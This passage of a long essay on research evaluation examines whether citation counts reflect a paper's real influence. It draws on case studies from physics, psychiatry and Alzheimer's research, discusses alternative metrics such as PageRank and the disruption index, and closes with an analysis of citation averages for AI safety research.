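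Physicists call this behaviour "ambulance chasing". Backović (2016), in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing*, modelled it by assuming that interest in a topic and the supply of unused ideas both decline from the day of the announcement. In the simplest version,

expected papers on day t = a / t

expected total after T days = a × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T)

where a is the number expected on the first day. The total rises steeply and then more and more slowly. With one more parameter to adjust the time scale, the model fitted nine bursts, including the one in 2011 about neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Its forecast for the 750 GeV signal was 271 papers by 1 June 2016, give or take 33. Strumia's list, from May, was already longer, so the model seems to have captured the shape of the burst better than its size.

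Backović thought that the chasers' motives were mostly scientific, but that ambition played a large part because success in particle physics depends so much on citation counts. The *Journal of High Energy Physics* refused for some time to publish any paper explaining the signal, while *Physical Review Letters* picked four. In *X(750)*, conference slides on the lessons of the episode, Sanz asked whether ambulance chasing was "a citation-collection exercise" and whether it put other areas at a disadvantage.

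*After the hangover* (2016), a post on the particle theorist's blog Resonaances, defends the response on the grounds that the measurement was simple, the explanations were plausible, and physicists had been waiting 30 years for a clue of this kind. The blogger had learned a lot of physics from the papers and suspected that fewer of them were useless than on an ordinary topic, but conceded that such long strings of references make citation counts a worse measure of impact. One reader replied that science would have lost nothing if theorists had waited half a year for more data. Another recalled that more than 500 speculative papers had once followed an anomaly in neutrinos from the Sun, and that an experiment in Japan confirmed one of the explanations using neutrinos from nuclear reactors.

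These arguments are about whether the effort was reasonable, not how much influence it had. The announcement changed what hundreds of theorists worked on for about eight months, but hardly any single theory paper can have done so, since the others would have appeared without it. Little lasted beyond some physics that the theorists learned while doing the work. CERN's *ICHEP 2016* (2016) suggests that the papers also helped to show how tightly earlier results had limited the possibilities for new particles.

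### A gene for depression

In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported in *Science* that a common genetic variation, 5-HTTLPR, affected whether stress led to depression. The variation has a short and a long form and lies beside the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that removes the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. Among 847 young adults in New Zealand, those with the short form were more likely to become depressed after stressful events, such as losing a job.

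Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR* (2019) puts the number of studies on the variation at 450. Some looked at whether the variation affected how well antidepressants worked, and a meta-analysis of 15 such studies found that it did. A cost-effectiveness analysis then supported testing patients before treating them.

*The Genetics of Major Depression* found in 2013 that researchers had tested almost 200 genes for a link with depression, and that few groups agreed with each other. It lists five meta-analyses of whether 5-HTTLPR directly raised the risk of depression. Their estimates of the increase in odds ranged from 5 to 20 per cent, and only three were statistically significant. Chance alone could produce many such findings. If researchers test 200 genes that have no effect, once each at the usual 5 per cent threshold, about ten will appear to matter.

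*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border, Keller and colleagues, 2019) was the decisive test. It examined the 18 genes that had featured in at least ten studies of depression, testing for direct effects and for interactions with the environment in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. Border and colleagues also showed that errors in measuring depression were unlikely to explain this, and concluded that most of the earlier findings were probably false positives. Keller explained in CU Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019) that depression is still inherited, but through a very large number of variants, each with a tiny effect.

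Caspi and colleagues' result did not hold up, but their paper influenced other researchers, who collected DNA, asked participants about stressful events and designed drug studies around the variation. It is unclear how much of this work would have happened anyway. Psychiatrists were testing individual genes before 2003, and the long list of genes they tried suggests that the programme did not depend on one paper. The paper probably did make combinations of one gene and one kind of stress a popular subject.

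The change lasted for more than a decade and then largely reversed. Most researchers moved to genome-wide association studies, which search the whole genome instead of testing a few candidate genes chosen in advance. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* cites the 2019 test as one reason for abandoning candidate genes. Some candidate-gene research continues. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review of whether particular genes alter the effect of exercise on depression, warns that a single common variant is unlikely to have a large, dependable effect.

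The citation count does not reflect any of this. The serotonin transporter paper ranks sixth in The Transmitter's *What are the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025). The accompanying text says it "revealed how the serotonin transporter gene moderates the impact of stress", but does not mention that the finding had failed a much larger test six years earlier.

### A retracted paper on Alzheimer's disease

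The brains of people with Alzheimer's disease contain plaques, which are deposits of a protein fragment called amyloid-beta. According to the amyloid hypothesis, the build-up of this fragment causes the disease. But the number of plaques poorly predicts how much memory a patient has lost, so many researchers came to suspect that smaller, soluble clumps of the fragment, called oligomers, cause the damage.

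In 2006 Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and colleagues at the University of Minnesota reported in *Nature* that they had found such an oligomer in mice, which they called Aβ*56, and that injecting it into young rats impaired their memory. In July 2022 the journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* that the neuroscientist Matthew Schrag had found signs of altered images in the paper. Ashe later acknowledged the manipulation and asked *Nature* to retract the paper, which by then had more than 2,500 citations, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Detours in the labyrinth of Alzheimer's disease*. The journal retracted it in 2024. Ashe still maintains that Aβ*56 exists.

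BioTechniques' *Most cited and most notorious* argues that the paper may have misled drug research. The biotechnology magazine GEN attributes "considerable influence" to it, and notes that 2,300 studies had cited it and that annual spending on amyloid projects by the US National Institutes of Health had reached $1.6 billion. The spending figure is weak evidence of that influence. Amyloid was already the leading explanation of the disease in 2006, largely because of genetic findings, so funding might have grown just as much without Aβ*56.

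Many Alzheimer's researchers think the paper had hardly any effect. Selkoe and Cummings say in a letter to *Science* (*Letter from Leading Alz Researchers*) that several groups had failed to reproduce the finding by 2008, and that the field then moved on. About 16 per cent of the Alzheimer's drugs in development relied on the amyloid hypothesis. Only a few of these directly targeted oligomers, and none specifically targeted Aβ*56. The neuroscientist Rudolph Tanzi suspected that people cited the paper so often only because it was in a famous journal, according to Being Patient's *Hyperbole, Misinfo*.

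Selkoe was a director of one company developing amyloid drugs, and Cummings had advised many more, so both had reasons to protect the hypothesis. But their main claim is easy to check, because companies disclose what their drugs target, and other accounts support it. Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ*56, Accused of Image Manipulation* includes a comment from the Uppsala scientist whose laboratory made the antibody that became the drug lecanemab. That work grew out of research published in 2001 on a rare mutation. Ashe, who had less reason to defend the drug companies, pointed out that they had mostly targeted the amyloid found in plaques, which her group considers a different type.

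The sceptics have the better case on drug development, but the paper did lead other laboratories to spend time on Aβ*56. Many researchers told Alzforum that they had tried and failed to reproduce the finding, and most of them never published those attempts. Few papers on the oligomer came from outside Ashe's and Lesné's own groups, so most of the citations were probably to the general idea that oligomers are toxic. Plenty of other papers could have been cited for that idea. Someone could test this explanation by reading a random sample of the citing papers and recording how many relied on Aβ*56 itself.

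This paper had manipulated images, but it seems to have redirected far less research than the depression paper, which contained no known misconduct. The seriousness of a paper's faults is a poor guide to how much damage it did.

### How often do highly cited findings fail?

Individual cases can't show how common such failures are. John Ioannidis tried to estimate the rate in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (2005). He examined 49 clinical studies published in leading medical journals between 1990 and 2003, each with more than 1,000 citations. In 45 of them, the researchers reported that a treatment or other intervention worked. He then looked for later studies that were larger or better designed.

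| What later studies found | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| A similar effect | 20 |
| A clearly weaker effect | 7 |
| No benefit, or harm | 7 |
| No adequate later test | 11 |

Later research contradicted or weakened 14 of the 45 claims, or 31 per cent. The proportion was higher for non-randomised studies (five of six) than for randomised trials (nine of 39).

These studies were inaccurate, but some of them had a large influence. One had linked hormone therapy after menopause with less heart disease. Partly for this reason, doctors prescribed hormones to millions of women until a large trial in 2002 found no such protection.

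Contradicted claims can also continue to be cited favourably. *Persistence of Contradicted Claims in the Literature* (2007), by Athina Tatsioni, Nikolaos Bonitsis and Ioannidis, examined three such claims. Two highly cited studies from 1993 had suggested that vitamin E protects against heart disease, but a large randomised trial in 2000 found no benefit. In 2005, half of the articles that cited the 1993 studies were still favourable to the claim. The other two claims were that beta-carotene prevents cancer and that oestrogen prevents Alzheimer's disease. In 2006, more than 60 per cent of the articles citing the original studies for these claims were still favourable. Authors who also cited the contradicting trials were more critical, so some of the others may not have known about those trials.

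In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy used three projects in which researchers had repeated published experiments, one in psychology, one in economics and one covering social science papers from *Nature* and *Science*. Papers whose results failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those whose results did replicate. The gap did not shrink after the failures became public, and only 12 per cent of later citations to the failed findings acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting.

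Later work casts doubt on the headline result. Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi (2023) used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely the findings of more than 14,000 psychology papers were to replicate, and found no relationship with citations. The economics project covered only 18 experiments and the *Nature* and *Science* project 21, and an average over so few papers can depend on one or two with very high citation counts. The 2023 study is much larger, but it relies on the model's estimates rather than repeated experiments. The safest reading is that a high citation count offers little assurance that a psychology finding will replicate, and may or may not be a bad sign.

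The evidence that failed replications go unnoticed is stronger. Paul von Hippel (2022) followed 98 of the psychology papers and estimated that a failed replication reduced citations by 5 to 9 per cent compared with a successful one, too little to distinguish from no effect. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication, so a researcher relying on citations would seldom learn that a result had failed to replicate.

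### When a field is new

Highly cited papers may be especially misleading in a young field. Ostinelli, Gambini and D'Agostino (2019) object to using citation counts to choose the papers that represent such a field in *On the potential distortions of highly cited papers in emerging research fields*, a commentary in a debate about research on gut bacteria and the brain. They argue that papers gain citations for several reasons besides merit, and that the most cited studies may then shape how the field develops.

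The biases they draw on include being less critical of fashionable topics, preferring positive results, and citing only papers that support one's own position. All three could matter more when a subject is new, because a famous paper may then be most of what there is to read, whereas a newcomer to an old field can check it against textbooks and decades of other results. Newman's work on first movers suggests that the famous paper in a new field will keep its lead in citations even when better studies appear.

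Ostinelli and colleagues also cite a 2009 study in which the neurologist Steven Greenberg traced how a claim about amyloid in a muscle disease came to be accepted as fact. Authors kept citing a few supportive papers and neglected those with contrary evidence. Reviews repeated the claim without adding data, and some researchers used it to justify grant applications. The citations themselves made the claim influential, because they made weak evidence look settled.

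This is a reason to read a new field's most cited papers with particular care, though it doesn't show that most of them are misleading. Some early papers are highly cited because they opened up the subject, as the scale-free networks paper did. Ostinelli and colleagues propose a different way of summarising a topic's core publications. Systematic searches, which collect every relevant study regardless of citation count, would at least reveal the contrary evidence.

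### What a few cases can support

People know about Lowry, 5-HTTLPR and Aβ*56 because something about them was surprising. Few people write long articles about highly cited papers that changed their fields in the expected way. Surprising cases can disprove the claim that every highly cited paper changes the direction of research, and they can show how a paper can be cited often without influencing its field much, but they can't show whether this happens to 5 per cent of highly cited papers or 50 per cent.

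Ioannidis's study avoids this problem because he chose papers by a rule instead of by reputation. But he asked whether the findings were correct, not whether they changed the field. To estimate how many highly cited papers did little to change their field's direction, a team would have to draw papers at random from, say, the top 1 per cent of a field and year, read the later research, and judge what each paper had changed without relying on its citation count. A modest sample would be informative, since if 30 of 60 randomly chosen papers had changed very little, the true share would probably lie between about 37 and 63 per cent.

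The judgements would still be difficult. A reader can say with some confidence that removing one theory paper from the physics burst would have made no difference, because hundreds of similar ones existed. For Caspi and colleagues' paper, the reader would have to guess what psychiatrists would have studied without it. Careful readers might well disagree, so the team would need at least two for each paper and would have to report how often they disagreed.

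## Can a paper's effect on later research be measured more directly?

In a large field, it would take years to read enough later work to judge what each highly cited paper changed. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that a computer can calculate for millions of papers and that reflect influence better than citation counts do. Some follow citations beyond the papers that cite a work directly, and others track a paper's vocabulary in later papers. The disruption index is based on whether papers that cite a given paper also cite the work it built on.

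### Giving more weight to citations from important papers

A citation count treats a citation from a landmark paper and one from an obscure paper as equal. PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages, treats them differently. For research papers, the usual version is

score = ½ × sum of (citing paper's score / citing paper's number of references) + an equal share for every paper

A paper with a score of 8 and 40 linked references adds ½ × 8/40 = 0.1 to the score of each work it cites. A paper with a score of 2 and 5 linked references adds more, ½ × 2/5 = 0.2. Every score depends on other scores, so the computer first gives all papers the same score, then repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

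References point backwards in time, so PageRank favours old papers. Mariani, Medo and Zhang (2016), in *Identification of milestone papers through time-balanced network centrality*, calculated PageRank for 449,935 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. The oldest 2.5 per cent of the papers had 4.6 times as many places in the top 1 per cent as they would have had if age made no difference, and the newest 2.5 per cent had none. To correct for age, they compared each paper's PageRank with the average for the 1,000 papers closest to it in age, using the same z-score that Newman had applied to citations.

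They tested the result on 87 "Milestone Letters", papers that the editors of *Physical Review Letters* chose for announcing significant discoveries or starting new areas of research. They calculated how high each milestone would have ranked each year after publication, using only the citations that existed by then. Age-corrected PageRank ranked the milestones higher than citation counts did at every age, even when the citation counts had the same correction. Uncorrected PageRank took 15 to 18 years to catch up. A second list, of 67 papers that led to Nobel Prizes, gave similar results.

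This is good evidence that it matters which papers cite a paper, as well as how many. Mariani and colleagues suggest that PageRank may work because important papers tend to cite other important papers. They also expect it to overrate new papers whose burst of citations is about to end and underrate those that will be recognized late.

The improvement over citation counts has limits, because most of the milestones were easy to find. *Unbiased evaluation of ranking metrics reveals consistent performance in science and technology* (Xu, Mariani and colleagues, 2020) used a longer list of 160 milestone papers from the same journals. These milestones had a median of 239 citations, compared with 5 for all the papers. Ranking papers by citations alone within each publication year put 70 per cent of the milestones in the top 1 per cent. The editors who chose the milestones may also have known which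 papers were famous.

Tests of this kind can give very misleading results if the experts prefer papers of a certain age. Xu and colleagues also used a list of 310 milestones in particle physics, 230 of which were among the oldest 2.5 per cent of papers in the database. Ranking the papers from oldest to newest put 70 per cent of these milestones in the top 1 per cent, more than any of the 17 measures they were testing. When they penalised measures for favouring papers of a particular age, age-corrected PageRank and a closely related measure did best in physics, particle physics and patents, and citation counts did significantly worse.

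Age-corrected PageRank doesn't make fields comparable. Vaccario and colleagues found that it still put too many environmental science papers in the top 1 per cent, probably because papers in that field received about twice as many citations as others in their data. Correcting for field as well gives every field the same average score, just as it does with citation counts.

### Following a paper's influence through later generations

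PageRank gives a paper one overall score, without showing where its influence went. della Briotta Parolo, Kujala and colleagues (2019), in *Going beneath the shoulders of giants*, designed a model of "persistent influence" that traces one paper at a time. The chosen paper starts with a value of 1, and all earlier and unrelated papers have 0. Each later paper then gets the average value of the works in its reference list:

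influence on a later paper = sum of the influence values of the works it cites / number of works it cites

Suppose paper B cites four works, one of which is the chosen paper. B's value is then 1/4 = 0.25. Paper C cites ten works, including the chosen paper and B, so its value is (1 + 0.25)/10 = 0.125. Paper D cites B and one unrelated work, so its value is 0.25/2 = 0.125, the same as C's, even though D does not cite the chosen paper. The chosen paper's total influence on the three is 0.5.

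The model could therefore recover some of the credit that a paper loses when authors cite a review or a later paper instead. But it relies on strong assumptions. It weights every reference equally, although authors surveyed by Teplitskiy and colleagues said most of their references had little influence on them. It also credits all of a paper's content to the works it cites, even when the paper contains new ideas.

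The team applied the model to a database of about 35 million publications. Roy Glauber's 1963 paper on the behaviour of photons, which later won him a Nobel Prize, had 473 direct citations, for example, but by 2008 chains of citations linked it to millions of papers. Nearly all of those papers had tiny influence values, so the number of papers linked this way is almost meaningless by itself.

Among 6.2 million papers with at least 20 citations, total persistent influence rose strongly with citation count. Papers with similar citation counts could still differ in persistent influence by a factor of a thousand or more.

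To test whether the difference was meaningful, della Briotta Parolo and colleagues compared each of 74 papers associated with Nobel Prizes with papers from the same year that had almost the same number of citations after ten years. In the long run, 50 of the Nobel papers had more citations than the average of their comparison group, but 65 had more persistent influence. This suggests that the measure captures something about prize-winning work that citation counts miss. However, the comparison papers could come from any field, and persistent influence grows with the literature that follows a paper, so some Nobel papers may have scored well because their fields expanded quickly.

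The model's more surprising rankings show its strengths and weaknesses. The paper whose rank improved most, a 1974 article on matching strands of DNA, ranked 37,588th among that year's papers by citations but fifth by persistent influence. It rose partly because several early works in molecular biology cited it, including the one that introduced the Southern blot, a standard test for finding a DNA sequence. This is a plausible case of forgotten influence, but a 1997 correction to an estimate of the number of new prostate cancer cases also rose, from 26,353rd to tenth. A paper can gain a lot of persistent influence by being cited for a number, even if the research that cites it would have been the same with a different number.

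### Do later papers adopt a paper's words?

If a paper changes what a field studies, the language of the field may change too. Gerrish and Blei (2010) used this idea in *A Language-based Approach to Measuring Scholarly Impact*. Their document influence model uses only the text and dates of papers, so it can find a paper's influence even when nobody cited it.

The model first sorts words into topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. A topic about translation software might contain "bilingual", "sentence" and "alignment". Each word has a weight that reflects how common it is in the topic, and these weights change over time. In simplified form,

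word's weight in the next period = its weight now + pull from current papers + random change

A paper's effect on a word's weight is the paper's influence score multiplied by the number of times it uses the word, and the effect is larger for rare words. The computer searches for the influence scores that best explain how the weights changed. A paper gets a high score if it uses words that soon become more common in its topic, and a low score if its words were already common or never spread.

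*Measuring discursive influence across scholarship* (Gerow, Hu and colleagues, 2018) extended the model to take account of authors, institutions and journals, and applied it to much larger collections. The table shows how closely the influence scores followed citation counts. Gerrish and Blei tried several numbers of topics, and the table gives the highest figures they obtained for their collections.

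| Study | Collection | Papers | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerrish and Blei | Computational linguistics | 7,561 | 0.37 |
| Gerrish and Blei | *Nature* | 34,418 | 0.28 |
| Gerrish and Blei | *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) | 12,145 | 0.20 |
| Gerow and colleagues | Physics abstracts | 251,382 | 0.32 |
| Gerow and colleagues | JSTOR, many subjects | 428,034 | Below 0.17 |

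These correlations are fairly weak, but they are not due to chance. When Gerrish and Blei shuffled the papers' dates and ran the model again, the correlation never rose above 0.018. Their model did only modestly better, though, than a simpler score that compared how often a paper's words appeared after its publication with how often they had appeared before. The simpler score's correlations were 0.20 in computational linguistics, 0.26 in *Nature* and 0.20 in PNAS.

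Influence scores differ from citation counts partly because some useful papers introduced no new wording. The most cited paper in the computational linguistics collection described the Penn Treebank, a large set of English sentences with their grammar marked up. It ranked only 2,569th of 7,561 by influence score because it described the data in conventional terms. Gerrish and Blei stress that the Treebank had a tremendous influence on the field, but of a kind their model was not designed to detect. The second most cited paper, which set out statistical models for machine translation, ranked sixth.

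Gerow and colleagues found a similar case in a 1939 article on how to mark turtles so that researchers can recognise them later. Ecologists still cite it often, but its influence on language was in the lowest percentile. They also looked at comments and replies in physics journals, many of which criticise earlier papers. Of these, 54 per cent had many citations but low influence scores, while 6 per cent had few citations but high scores. Their explanation is that a refutation can end a line of research without giving anyone new words to use. This is a serious gap in the measure, because persuading a field to abandon a mistake is one of the clearest ways to change its direction.

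The measure has the opposite problem too, since a paper can use words before they become common without causing anyone else to adopt them. A short 1969 column, *How to be Overtaken by Success*, got the highest score among the 34,418 items from *Nature*. It was about a proposed American law on funding for postgraduate education, and Gerrish and Blei found no citation data for it. They praise the column for anticipating changes in science education, but a journalist who reports on a debate will naturally use the words that become common as the debate grows, so it seems very unlikely that the column caused the change.

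The scores that Gerow and colleagues calculate also depend partly on who wrote a paper and where it appeared. If a well-known economist's papers tend to precede changes in language, the model raises its estimate for that economist's other papers. This helps predict citations, but it makes the score less useful for measuring one particular paper's effect.

### How the disruption index works

Two papers can both have great influence, one by making earlier work obsolete and the other by making it more useful. The disruption index tries to tell them apart. It sorts later papers into three groups, usually using the first five years after publication:

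disruption = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references, and R is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper. If F is 60, B is 20 and R is 120, the score is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20 + 120) = 0.2.

The index runs from −1 to 1. A high score means that later authors cite the paper without citing its sources, as if it had replaced them. A negative score means that most authors who cite the paper also cite its sources.

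*The decline of disruptive science and technology* (Park, Leahey and Funk, 2021) compares two papers that both led to Nobel Prizes and received more than 100 citations within five years. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62, because it superseded earlier proposals. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons scores −0.22, because it built on established theorems that physicists continued to cite.

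The index is therefore a poor measure of how much influence a paper had. Kohn and Sham's paper ranked first in Mariani and colleagues' physics database, with or without the correction for age, even though its disruption score is negative. In the earlier example, dividing all three groups by ten would reduce the number of papers citing the focal paper from 80 to 8 but leave the score at 0.2.

The index also doesn't have a simple relationship with citation counts. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, note that earlier studies found lower disruption among papers with more citations. But they warn that citation counts have risen over time while disruption scores have fallen, so the two could be correlated even if neither affected the other.

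### Has science become less disruptive?

Park and colleagues calculated the index for about 25 million papers published from 1945 to 2010. The average fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. They concluded that papers had become less likely to push science in new directions, and linked this to scientists relying on a narrower range of earlier work. A later version, published in *Nature* in 2023, received much attention and prompted several attempts to show that the decline was not real.

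One objection is that missing references can inflate the score. If a database has no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so the paper scores exactly 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Watson and Crick's paper had six references, and its score would rise from 0.62 to 1 if a database lost them. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found 972,161 papers with a score of 1 in the original data. A fault in the plotting software had left these papers off the graphs of the score distribution, but the averages included them. When these papers were excluded, the decline almost disappeared.

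Holst and colleagues could not check how many references these papers had in the original database, so they used SciSciNet instead. There, 97 per cent of papers with a score of 1 had no recorded references, and such papers became rarer over time. They opened 100 of these papers and found that 93 did have references. By their account, the graphs mainly show that databases got better at recording references.

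Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) that about a fifth of the items they could check in the critics' sample were not research. The sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides and *The Cat in the Hat Comes Back*, which have no references for a database to miss. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues had opened, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had recorded the references properly for 45. So missing references were a much bigger problem in the critics' database than in Web of Science, the original one.

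Park and colleagues also showed that a decline remains after leaving out papers without references, or after applying the critics' own statistical adjustment to the original data. With the adjustment, the average paper's score fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. They call this fall important because it is close to the difference in score between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, but it is only about a fifth of the falls they first reported for the social and physical sciences. The original graphs therefore greatly exaggerated the decline, as the critics said, though the critics were wrong that none was left.

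The other main objection is citation inflation. As reference lists get longer, later papers are more likely to cite at least one of the focal paper's sources, which increases R. If R rose from 120 to 320 in the earlier example, the score would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, even though the same papers cited the focal paper.

Petersen and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial citation networks. Average disruption kept falling in networks where reference lists kept growing, but began to rise in those where the growth was stopped partway through. They also studied real papers in PNAS, which from 2011 published some longer articles online only, as "PNAS Plus". The PNAS Plus articles had 57 references on average, compared with 41 in the ordinary articles, but received similar numbers of citations. Their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the difference in the number of references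 accounted for all of that gap.

Petersen and colleagues found almost no trend in 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 after adjusting for reference lists, citations and team size. This doesn't rule out an earlier decline, since Park and colleagues found the steepest falls in the first decades after 1945.

Park and colleagues had tried to correct for longer reference lists from the start, and say that nearly 100 studies have since found a decline, including some that don't use citations. A few found rising disruption in young fields such as AI and fetal surgery, which suggests that the index can also go up. The evidence from paper titles in their original study is weaker. The number of different words fell as a share of all the words in the titles, but this tends to happen whenever the number of titles grows, because common words are repeated.

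Average disruption probably fell somewhat after 1945, but by much less than the first graphs suggested. A lower average would not mean that important discoveries had become rarer, because Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed nearly constant while the number of other papers grew enormously. The dispute is a good reason to compare individual papers' disruption scores only when the papers are of similar age and have similar numbers of recorded references.

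### When the most cited papers keep their places

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans studied citations in 241 subjects and found another sign that large fields may be slow to change direction. When a field published more papers in a year, a larger share of its citations went to already highly cited papers. The list of the most cited papers also changed less from year to year, and new papers were less likely to join it.

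Chu and Evans suggest that when too many new papers appear for researchers to read carefully, researchers rely on the papers everybody already knows. This makes it hard for promising ideas to get enough attention to challenge established ones. If so, a paper's high rank in a large field is weaker evidence of continuing influence than the same rank in a small one, because the paper may keep its rank only because newer papers get too little attention to displace it.

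A more favorable explanation is that a mature field may have settled on good methods, and its researchers may keep citing the papers that describe those methods because they still use them. This is partly why the paper on Lowry's protein test kept its place in the rankings for decades. We can't tell the two explanations apart from citation rankings alone. Chu and Evans also report that new papers in large fields are less disruptive, but this result relies on the disruption index and needs the same caution as the decline over time. Their finding about the rankings does not depend on the index.

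### Which measures come close to showing cause?

Suppose two laboratories independently discover the same way to make a battery last longer. One publishes in March, and the other abandons the paper it would have published in May. Hundreds of teams cite the March paper, build on it and adopt its terms. The paper would score well on PageRank, persistent influence and the language model's measure, and might also count as highly disruptive. Yet without it, nearly all of the same research would have happened two months later.

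PageRank and persistent influence cannot show whether another paper was about to have the same effect as the one being studied, because they use only the citations that authors made. The disruption index has the same limitation, although it can show that authors stopped citing older work after a paper appeared.

Gerow and colleagues come closest to asking the right question, because they estimate how a topic's later language would have looked without a given paper. They subtract the paper's words, weighted by its influence score, from the model's description of the topic, and measure how much the description changes. For example, they estimate that Philip Wallace's 1947 paper on the structure of graphite began contributing much more to the language of materials research in 2001, around the time physicists were learning to isolate graphene, a single layer of graphite.

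But this calculation removes the paper without allowing for another to take its place. In the battery example, it would delete the March paper's words and assume that the second laboratory published nothing. It also assumes that the influence score is correct, but the column in *Nature* shows that a paper can get a very high score for being early.

Better evidence would come from events that changed how many people saw a paper for reasons unrelated to its content. The three months without *The New York Times* were one such event, but that study measured only the effect of publicity on citations. Researchers could use similar events to test whether publicity also changed the methods, questions or vocabulary of later papers. The result would be an average over many papers, so a historian still couldn't use it to determine what Watson and Crick's paper changed, but it would show how much extra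 attention alone can change a field.

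## What do citation averages show about AI research?

AI safety research looks influential by citations per publication. The averages mentioned earlier, 28 citations for a safety article and 16 for an AI article in general, come from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) and cover 2018 to 2023. ETO's previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, reported averages of 33 and 16 for 2017 to 2022.

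Total citations to safety research rose from roughly 990,000 to 1.26 million between the two editions, so the fall in the average from 33 to 28 doesn't show that the field lost influence. The average fell because the number of articles grew faster, from about 30,000 to about 45,000. The later edition also covered a period one year later, which removed the articles from 2017, which had had the longest to collect citations, and added those from 2023, which had had the shortest. Safety research grew especially fast in 2023, so the newest articles had a large weight in the average.

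### A broad definition of safety

No journal or database category defines AI safety, so ETO had to decide which articles to count. It includes research on ensuring that AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. This covers aligning systems with human values, explaining their decisions, reducing bias, and making them robust to noisy or misleading data. Staff labelled a sample of articles by hand and used simple rules, some based on keywords, to label many more. ETO then trained a classifier on those labels to sort the rest.

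The definition usually excludes research agendas, arguments about what fairness means, and articles that mainly reframe a problem. Some early work on aligning advanced AI took these forms.

ETO's newer figures imply about 56,000 safety articles from 2019 to 2024. Under a narrower classification, which separates safety from fairness, explainability and ordinary reliability, only 585 papers accepted by the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in the same years count as safety research. The second count is lower partly because it covers just three conferences, but ETO's average probably reflects work on explainability, robustness and fairness much more than work on keeping highly capable systems under control.

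The size of safety research's citation lead also depends on the comparison group. AI research in general includes nearly 200,000 articles from 2019 to 2024 that apply AI to medicine, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on AI systems and defences against them, is a closer match for safety research. American safety articles averaged 48.1 citations, 42 per cent more than American AI articles in general but only 11 per cent more than American adversarial machine learning articles, which averaged 43.3 according to ETO's *Adversarial machine learning*. For Chinese articles, the same change of comparison group reduces the lead from 59 to 37 per cent.

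### What explains the lead?

The table combines ETO's 2019 to 2024 figures for safety research and for all AI research. The last column divides each country's number of top-cited safety articles by its total number of safety articles.

| | Growth in safety articles | Citations per safety article | Citations per AI article | Safety articles among the top 10% of their year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 48.1 | 33.9 | 13.9% |
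| China | 365% | 35.5 | 22.3 | 13.5% |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 37.8 | 34.2 | 12.7% |
| Germany | 139% | 32.3 | 27.1 | 10.2% |
| India | 1,481% | 13.0 | 11.4 | 4.3% |

India's average is low partly because its output grew so quickly that most of its articles are very recent. Suppose each country's output grew at its own steady rate, and articles in both India and the United States averaged 60 citations if published in 2019, 50 if published in 2020, and so on down to 10 for 2024. American articles would average about 32 citations and Indian ones about 21, a ratio of 1.5. The actual ratio is 3.7, so age can explain only part of the gap.

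The rest of the gap is found across AI research as a whole. American AI articles average 3.0 times as many citations as Indian ones, and the growth rates are closer than in safety, at 35 per cent for American articles and 212 per cent for Indian ones. The same rough correction for age reduces both this ratio and the one for safety to about 2.5. The remaining gap could reflect the quality of the articles, where they appeared or how well known their authors were, but it is no reason to think that Indian safety research does worse than other Indian AI research.

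Age cannot explain why safety articles have a higher citation average than other AI articles. In all nine countries that appear in ETO's top-ten lists for both safety and AI, safety output grew faster than AI output. Safety articles are therefore probably younger, which should lower their average. But faster growth also raises the average, because each older article has more new ones that might cite it. Averages for single years would separate the two effects, but ETO doesn't publish them.

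Authors' locations explain some of the lead. Across the nine countries, safety articles average about 38 citations and AI articles about 24. A larger share of safety articles are American, and American articles tend to be cited more across AI. If AI research had the same mix of countries as safety research, its average would be about 27, so the mix accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap. This is only approximate, because an article with authors in two countries is counted once for each.

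A few very highly cited articles don't explain safety's lead either, at least in the United States. The 1,643 American articles in safety's top 10 per cent received about 68 per cent of all citations to American safety articles, but the remaining 10,186 still averaged about 18 citations. American AI articles as a whole averaged about 10.5 when those in AI's top 10 per cent are excluded. Even without the top group, the average describes few safety articles well.

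ETO's *Documentation* defines top-cited articles as the most cited 10 per cent from each publication year. This corrects for most differences in age and prevents one enormous citation count from determining the result. The share of articles that are top-cited is still much lower for India than for the United States, so age alone doesn't explain India's low citation average. China's share is almost the same as that of the United States, although its average is 26 per cent lower. Newer articles and fewer extremely highly cited ones probably explain much of the gap in averages.

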